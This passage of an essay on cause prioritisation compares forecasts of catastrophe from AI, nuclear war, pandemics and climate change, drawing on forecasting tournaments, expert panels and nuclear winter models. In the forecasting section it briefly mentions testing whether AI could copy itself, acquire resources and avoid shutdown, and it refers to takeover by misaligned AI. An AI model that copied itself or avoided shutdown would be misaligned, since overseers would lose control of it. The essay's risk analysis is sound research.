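Duffy considers scenarios 1 and 2 extremely plausible, 3 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible and 10 to 12 implausible. For a neutral donor, a project must cut risk by an average of about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as bednets. Cage-free campaigns beat risk reduction in scenarios 1 to 9 if hens' "welfare range" (how much they can feel compared with humans) is fairly large.

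Even slight aversion to making no difference rules out most of the projects. In that column, a project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe, so the project in scenario 7 is ruled out despite its 81% chance of lowering the risk. In the last column, a project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. The reliable projects then keep most of their value, and only those that will probably do nothing and could easily backfire turn negative.

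Duffy writes that aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential-risk work compare better with other causes. But in her figures for scenario 7, this aversion shrinks its lead over bednets from about 40 times to 6. This may be partly because the bad outcomes she considers include immense suffering among hens and shrimp as well as existential catastrophe. The dam example shows only that this aversion can favour work on AI risk.

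The results also depend on how long the benefits last. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy finds that if the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years, existential-risk projects beat the next-best options by 5 to 100 times for a risk-neutral donor. But a donor who wants at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving ten wouldn't fund any of these projects.

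Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and disagreement about them can matter as much as attitudes to risk. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption implies 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, half the average in scenario 1. If AI risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, the same reasoning gives 10 basis points, more than the average in any scenario Duffy considers credible.

### Tiny chances of vast value

If 10^24 future lives are at stake, even a minuscule chance of saving them has a higher expected value than anything a donor could achieve for certain. Critics call this reasoning fanaticism. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future, so its expected value is higher even if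 that chance is 1 in 10^100.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard this is to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, and each later swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

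One option is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, a view Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Another is timidity, the view that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Timidity has strange results, though it sounds sensible. If value has a ceiling, ending extreme poverty could be almost worthless just because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to prefer a long shot because they are unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists found. He concludes that accepting fanaticism is the lesser evil.

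How much of this applies to AI depends on which probability we consider. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* gives two proposed cut-offs for ignoring a risk: 1 in 10,000, from Buffon, and 1 in 144,768, from Condorcet. Even a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe is ten times Buffon's cut-off, but the chance that a particular contribution prevents it can be much smaller. The next table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that each $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes.

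| Contribution | If AI risk is 0.1% | If AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A government can therefore fund AI safety without betting on absurdly small chances, but a private donor usually can't. Kosonen replies that donors should consider what they can do together. If an asteroid were approaching and each of many cheap defences had only a tiny chance of stopping it, ignoring tiny chances would mean launching none of them, even though launching them all would almost certainly work. One reader of the summary objected that a utilitarian donor controls only their own gift, so what the group could achieve shouldn't matter to them. Still, it is hard to find a rule that excludes AI work and little else. Kokotajlo (2018) observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*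 that rules for ignoring tiny chances tend to count against seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors too.

The donor's case doesn't need astronomical numbers either. If AI risk is 10% and a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, a $10,000 gift saves 50 lives in expectation, against 2.5 from bednets. If the risk is 0.1%, the gift saves only half a life. The version with 10^24 future lives is fanatical in a way this one isn't, because it would still favour AI if the chance of success were a trillion times smaller.

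### Choosing without knowing which view is right

One approach is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. A donor estimates how good each option would be if a given view were true, multiplies by their confidence in that view, and adds up the results. Philosophers call this maximising expected choice-worthiness. The method needs a common scale, but there is no agreed way to convert a repaid injustice into units of happiness. A view with enormous stakes can also outweigh all the others. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI work is 40 trillion times as cost-effective as bednets, so it ranks higher even for someone who gives longtermism a one in a trillion chance of being right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who uses this method and has any confidence in recklessness must be reckless.

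Bargaining keeps one view from swamping the others. The donor imagines a delegate for each view, with influence in proportion to the donor's confidence in that view, and asks what the delegates would agree on. If the longtermist delegate cares most about the donor's career and the delegate for people alive today cares most about the money, they might settle on a job in AI policy and donations to bednets. The outcome depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, which is not obvious.

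Dividing the budget in proportion to one's confidence is simpler and needs no common scale. But it usually lowers expected value for small donors, because their gifts won't exhaust the best opportunity. Buchak finds that splitting can make sense for someone averse to the worst outcomes when one charity tends to succeed where the other fails. If many others already fund one of the charities, though, giving everything to the other may be the better hedge.

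Rethink Priorities calculates the value of its options under several theories of risk and looks for options that do well under all of them. Cage-free campaigns do, but most of the existential-risk projects that Duffy modelled do not. Anyone fairly confident that the long-run future matters most would give up a lot of expected value by choosing options this way.

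## Forecasts that compare AI with other sources of catastrophe

The 10% risk from AI that Shulman and Thornley borrowed comes from a table in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all hazards was 1 in 6, more than half of it from AI. These were one philosopher's judgements, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, but people quoted them widely because there were few other estimates. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the economist Ezra Karger recalls finding only a hasty survey at a conference and a few reports from think tanks.

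In a talk in early 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions path no longer looked plausible and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the US and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He described the changes in pandemic and AI risk as mixed. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, when experts had expected at least two, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models learn a lot about human values from their training text, unlike the game-playing systems Ord had worried about, and governments had begun to pay attention to AI, but the largest technology companies were now racing each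 other. He gave no new probabilities, because none had changed much relative to the rounding. When a reader pointed out that climate scientists now expect more damage at a given temperature, Ord conceded that "mixed" might describe climate change as well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is a research director, collected the same kind of estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but the superforecasters must be the larger group because 88 of them answered the AI questions. Only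 about 30 AI experts answered, and Karger says there were around ten nuclear experts.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the institute merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, the teams saw each other's forecasts and could revise again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treats the results as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, though he adds that this doesn't make them correct.

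The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more if those predictions were right. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with Ord's figures alongside. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. For AI and nuclear war, the expert forecasts come from specialists in each hazard.

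| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.01% |
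| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Nuclear war therefore ranks higher for a donor who counts only people alive today than for a longtermist, as it does with Ord's figures.

Hadshar writes that the superforecasters agreed with Ord about the ratios between hazards, though not about the absolute levels. But Ord's figures make AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figures make it five times as dangerous. Ord also put engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. Some of the difference may come from Ord's broader definition. Nobody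 had to defend the pathogen figures to the other group, either, because they come from a separate survey after the tournament. The funders had worried that debating the question might spread dangerous ideas.

The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical answers about asteroids, volcanoes and similar risks, for which there is a long record to work from. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. The two groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI.

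This disagreement matters a lot to a donor. Suppose an AI catastrophe kills 800 million people, roughly the minimum to count as a catastrophe, and that $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. With the superforecasters' probability of 2.13%, AI work saves a life for about $5,900, somewhat worse than the $4,000 for bednets. With the AI experts' 12%, it saves one for about $1,000. Both costs would be lower if the catastrophes killed more people, and the assumption about what $1 billion can buy is at least as uncertain as the forecasts.

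The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, the superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which would explain why they wanted extra money to go to AI even though they thought nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe.

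### Why debate changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute paid participants to persuade each other, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the discussion below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

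Forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have disagreed less about AI in particular than about how fragile the world is. If so, the forecasts are better evidence of how the hazards compare than of how large any of them is.

To find out whether more time would help, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder (now called Coefficient Giving), and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

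During the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Poor communication doesn't seem to explain why the groups didn't converge, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

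The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair's risk estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The effect is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, though it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%.

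The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the risk of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a large fall in wellbeing, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

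Several sceptics of this kind thought a risk of 1% or less was still far too high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance of the same. A sceptic could reasonably fund malaria nets now and leave most AI work to a later generation, but these sceptics didn't quite describe their position that way.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

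The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

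By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

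There is some reason to think the superforecasters were also wrong about AI risk. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI that can fully replace human labour at low cost, or something as transformative, arrived by 2070. The AI experts' forecast rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition. Anyone who now thinks such AI is much more likely than these groups did in 2022 has reason to raise the forecasts, perhaps by a factor of three or four.

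The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk were all close to zero. Experts and superforecasters were nearly identical in accuracy. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one person's estimates.

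### The 2026 expert panel

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly over three years. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about the chance of a catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers, again for an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

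| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk from all causes at 15% by 2100. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's estimate for all causes. The median share among experts was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress.

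Combining medians is only a rough method, but these figures imply that the experts put the risk from everything other than AI at about 5% in either scenario. AI's share grows because their estimate of the risk from AI rises. On this evidence, whether AI is the largest source of catastrophic risk depends heavily on how fast it improves.

None of these figures is an overall forecast. To get one, you would have to multiply each by the chance of its scenario. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4%:

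0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

At a 75% chance of rapid progress, the answer would be 8%. In reality, progress could also fall somewhere in between.

LEAP's earlier results don't supply the missing probabilities, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to guess what share of the panel would later say each scenario best matched reality, not how likely each scenario was. *Introducing LEAP* first reported the answers as probabilities, and the institute corrected it after critics noticed. People also sometimes quote the 10% as if it showed what experts think will happen. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament did give an overall forecast, and at 12% it was higher than this panel's figure for rapid progress alone. But the two groups had different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

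The panel did expect AI to cause harm on a smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists disagreed about whether harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected earlier disasters to prompt governments to act.

A death toll also leaves out some of what people fear from AI. A lasting dictatorship wouldn't appear in the table unless it also killed hundreds of millions of people. The median expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now.

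### Asking AI safety leaders

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

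The question was broader than LEAP's in some ways, because it covered every cause and included disempowerment without death. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. But the main problem is selection bias. Someone who considered the arguments and put the risk at 0.1% would probably have chosen another career. Readers of the results added that the invitations favoured one cluster of like-minded people, and that some of the field's sharpest critics of the consensus might not have attended.

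The survey is more useful as evidence of what insiders think their field lacks. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. But one reader objected that the organisers' reading list included essays favouring work on preventing people from seizing power. An organiser replied that many attendees had formed their views long before, and had probably answered before reading the essays.

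Selection bias also affects the 2022 tournament, though less severely. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has promoted concern about AI for years, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect whom the institute recruited.

### Anchors, tiny probabilities and double counting

A question's phrasing can affect the answer more than who is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought phrasing would sway the tournament's participants less, since the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. However, the background material for the AI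 question listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to exceed it, which would mean the tournament's forecasts partly reflected the earlier estimates they were meant to improve on.

Karger says that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very small probabilities from people, because most forecasting research uses questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.01% and 0.0001%. Participants also remembered teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

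Calculating the probability instead doesn't necessarily help. One reader of Ord's 2024 update had used the historical record of wars to estimate the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, more than 800,000 times lower than his reading of Ord's figure. But if there is a 1% chance that Ord is right, the estimate should be thousands of times higher. Estimates this small depend heavily on the model being right, so the extinction columns deserve less trust than the catastrophe columns.

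Because the hazards overlap, it can also be hard to attribute a catastrophe to one of them. Forecasters in the tournament listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people, so the same disaster could fall under two headings. The LEAP panelists who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others on the panel saw nuclear war and pandemics as serious risks in their own right.

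Counting a pandemic that AI helped to start under pandemics instead of AI can change how the risks rank without changing the danger. If 3 of the 10 percentage points that the median expert gave to AI came from such pandemics, moving them to the pandemic column would cut AI's share of the 15% total from 67% to 47%. A donor who wants to prevent such a pandemic could pay for safeguards on AI models or for better air filtration, and AI's share of the total doesn't help the donor choose between them.

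The hardest problem with these forecasts is that nobody can score them. As a substitute, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other participants' forecasts, and the best scorers gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% among all AI experts. But the superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting each other, and they are a small community who talk to one another a lot. The organisers also suspect that people find it easier to hold extreme views when they can't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next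 few years.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether AGI has arrived, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about which group's extinction forecast was better. Someone who initially thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% were equally likely to be right should then be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

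## Historical records and physical models of nuclear war and climate change

Historians can count nuclear crises and false alarms, and physics connects smoke and carbon dioxide to temperature. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have less evidence, because no such catastrophe has happened and no physical law connects an AI system's capabilities to the number of people it might kill. Still, neither the historical record nor the physical models directly give a probability of extinction from nuclear war or climate change. There has been no full-scale nuclear war, and the models mostly predict temperatures and harvests, not what survivors would do.

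### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945. One simple way to turn that into an annual risk is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of times it could have. From 1946 to 2026 there were 81 years and no attacks:

(0 + 1) ÷ (81 + 2) = 1.2% per year

This is only a starting point, because 81 years without nuclear war are consistent with very different levels of risk. The chance of such a run is 92% if the true risk is 0.1% a year, 44% if it is 1%, and 5% if it is about 3.6%. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely but does little to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Hellman, who applies engineers' methods of risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, notes that at 1% a year, a child born today is more likely than not to experience a nuclear war. Over 85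 years, the chance of one is 57% at 1% a year and 8% at 0.1%.

The rule also treats every year alike. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), by a group of forecasters, considers 0.38% a year too high an estimate of the risk of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia since the Cold War, because governments have learnt from close calls and have new ways to de-escalate. But Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) note in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that nine countries now have nuclear weapons, several of them have recently been at war, and the last treaty capping the largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

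*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates wars between countries from 1823 to 2003, using a model in which the risk of war is constant and a few wars are far larger than the rest. Most simulations contain a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940, so that period is weak evidence that the world has become safer. The model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. It can't show whether nuclear weapons make such a war less likely, but a war that size today would probably involve countries that have them.

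Near misses seem to offer more data. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways a nuclear war could start and list 60 incidents, including the Second World War. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, describes several near misses. In one, engineers accidentally loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into the US missile warning system. In another, the Soviet Union mistook a 1983 NATO exercise for real preparations for nuclear war.

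Counting these incidents adds little to an estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war. Excluding the Second World War, there were 59 in about 72 years, or 0.82 a year, and none led to nuclear war. The rule of succession gives the next incident a 1 in 61 chance of doing so, which at that rate is a risk of 1.3% a year. Applying the rule to the 72 years without nuclear war, ignoring the incidents, gives the same result. A longer list of incidents raises their estimated frequency but lowers the estimated chance that each one escalates.

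Knowing how close each incident came to nuclear war would help more, but experts disagree about that. During the Cuban missile crisis, US forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, the submarine never came close to firing. A one in three chance of nuclear war that day would alone add 0.4 percentage points to the average annual risk since 1945, while a one in a thousand chance would add almost nothing. Baum and colleagues decline to estimate the probability of nuclear war because they think it would take too much guesswork.

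### The Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear study

The largest survey of nuclear experts produced lower estimates than the simple base rate. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. That threshold is about one-eightieth of the 10% of humanity used in the 2022 tournament. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public.

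The next table converts these answers into annual risks and sets them beside the base rate and four earlier estimates that CRASSH collected.

| Event | Basis of the estimate | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack | Rule of succession | 1.2% |
| Nuclear war | Lundgren's study of the past 66 years | Over 1% |
| Nuclear war between the US and Russia | 2013 model | 0.001–7% |
| Nuclear war from a crisis like Cuba | 2008 model | 0.02–0.5% |
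| Over 10 million deaths | Median expert, 2024 | 0.24% |
| Over 10 million deaths | Median superforecaster, 2024 | 0.05% |
| A war that could cause extinction | 2015 survey of experts | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different events. The median expert's 0.24% is compatible with the base rate if one nuclear attack in five leads to more than 10 million deaths. Participants with low forecasts argued that a toll that high would require attacks on major cities. But the last two rows are hard to reconcile, since a war that could end humanity should be much rarer than one that kills 10 million people.

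The experts also disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and a third of all participants gave at least one forecast so inconsistent with their other answers that the researchers discarded it. Earlier surveys give little reason to think experts' figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome under their forecast.

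Williams and colleagues learnt more by asking participants what would change their forecasts. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would more than double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought fighting between Russia and the US was less likely, at 5%, but would triple the risk. Participants attributed the risk fairly evenly to five rivalries, with slightly more to Russia and NATO. Most would not change their forecast if the US promised never to use nuclear weapons first. About 15% would lower their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, because they thought it might frighten governments into acting.

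### From detonation to famine

How many people a nuclear war would kill depends mainly on what happens after the explosions. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned, describes the steps. Heat from a detonation sets buildings alight several kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the rubble. If these merge into a firestorm, the rising column of hot air may carry soot into the stratosphere. Soot can stay there for years, whereas rain would wash it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The soot blocks sunlight, which cools the land quickly and changes rainfall. Harvests then fail even in countries far from the war.

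Xia and colleagues quantified this in 2022 by combining models of climate, crops and fisheries. Each war they simulated lasts a week. The table shows three of their cases.

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
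| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Famine accounts for over 90% of the deaths in every row. In the largest war, the calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90%.

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people. If people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, even the 47-million-tonne case would leave enough for everyone. Nobody expects that, but emergency trade or new food sources could save a large share of the 2.5 billion. However, Robock and colleagues think current models probably underestimate the harm because they leave out fallout, extra ultraviolet radiation, and the loss of fertiliser, transport and workers.

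Most of the scientific dispute is about what happens before the cooling, namely how much burns and how high the soot rises. Several groups get similar cooling when they start with similar amounts of smoke. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that modelled such a war. A group from universities and a civilian research centre found that it would cause a nuclear winter, while a group from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found that it would not.

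Critics complained that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ran for too short a time, and ignored the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists report more simulations with different amounts of fuel. They accept that their fire never became a firestorm, but argue that one is unlikely in the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They also agree that the effect of water vapour needs more research. It could matter a great deal, because smoke rises much higher in simulations that include moisture.

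Wildfires provide a partial test of nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further, as the models predict. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest case in the table, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

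There are reasons to be suspicious of both sides in the debate over how severely nuclear war would affect the climate. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly played them down. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in doing so, because a first strike makes less sense if the resulting cold would also starve the attacker. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* adds that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code. It also notes that a small number of researchers produced most of the work finding severe effects, often from the same underlying model data, and that critics consider these researchers' assumptions too pessimistic.

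The National Academies did no modelling and largely avoided choosing between the two groups. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. It also thought that a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its large scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the US–Russia war in the table. Robock and colleagues take the review as confirmation that nuclear winter is a real danger, while Ross describes it as concluding that too much remains unknown to say what a given war would do. Both descriptions are fair, because the world would cool severely if enough soot got high enough, but nobody knows how much soot a war would produce. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

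### Extinction or collapse

Even the worst of these famines leaves survivors. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia could still feed its people, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Unequal sharing of food raises the death toll in milder famines but makes extinction less likely in extreme ones, because equal shares of too little food would starve everyone. Luke Oman, who modelled nuclear winter with Robock, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction.

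Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% over the century. Combined with the higher of Oman's two guesses, that gives a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction through nuclear winter. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times higher. Almost all of the difference must come from civilisation collapsing and never recovering, or from some route to extinction that the models leave out.

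People who worry about collapse think nuclear war is more dangerous than its death toll suggests. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) consider nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expect it to badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Starving survivors might die out in a pandemic that a functioning world could contain. People who expect recovery reply that survivors would live in many separate places and have generations to rebuild. No model covers recovery, and a worldwide industrial economy has never collapsed before. Someone who thinks recovery is very likely has little reason to treat nuclear war as an existential risk, but may still think it could kill more people than anything else in the next few decades.

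### AI in early warning and command

In past false alarms, as CRASSH puts it, cool heads tended to prevail. AI could help by distinguishing a real missile from a faulty sensor, giving leaders more time to think. It could also make things worse if officers trust its warnings too readily or each side fears that the other's machines will act faster than people can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) finds that the barriers to putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications are falling significantly. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* counts AI in military decision-making among the five main risks it covers.

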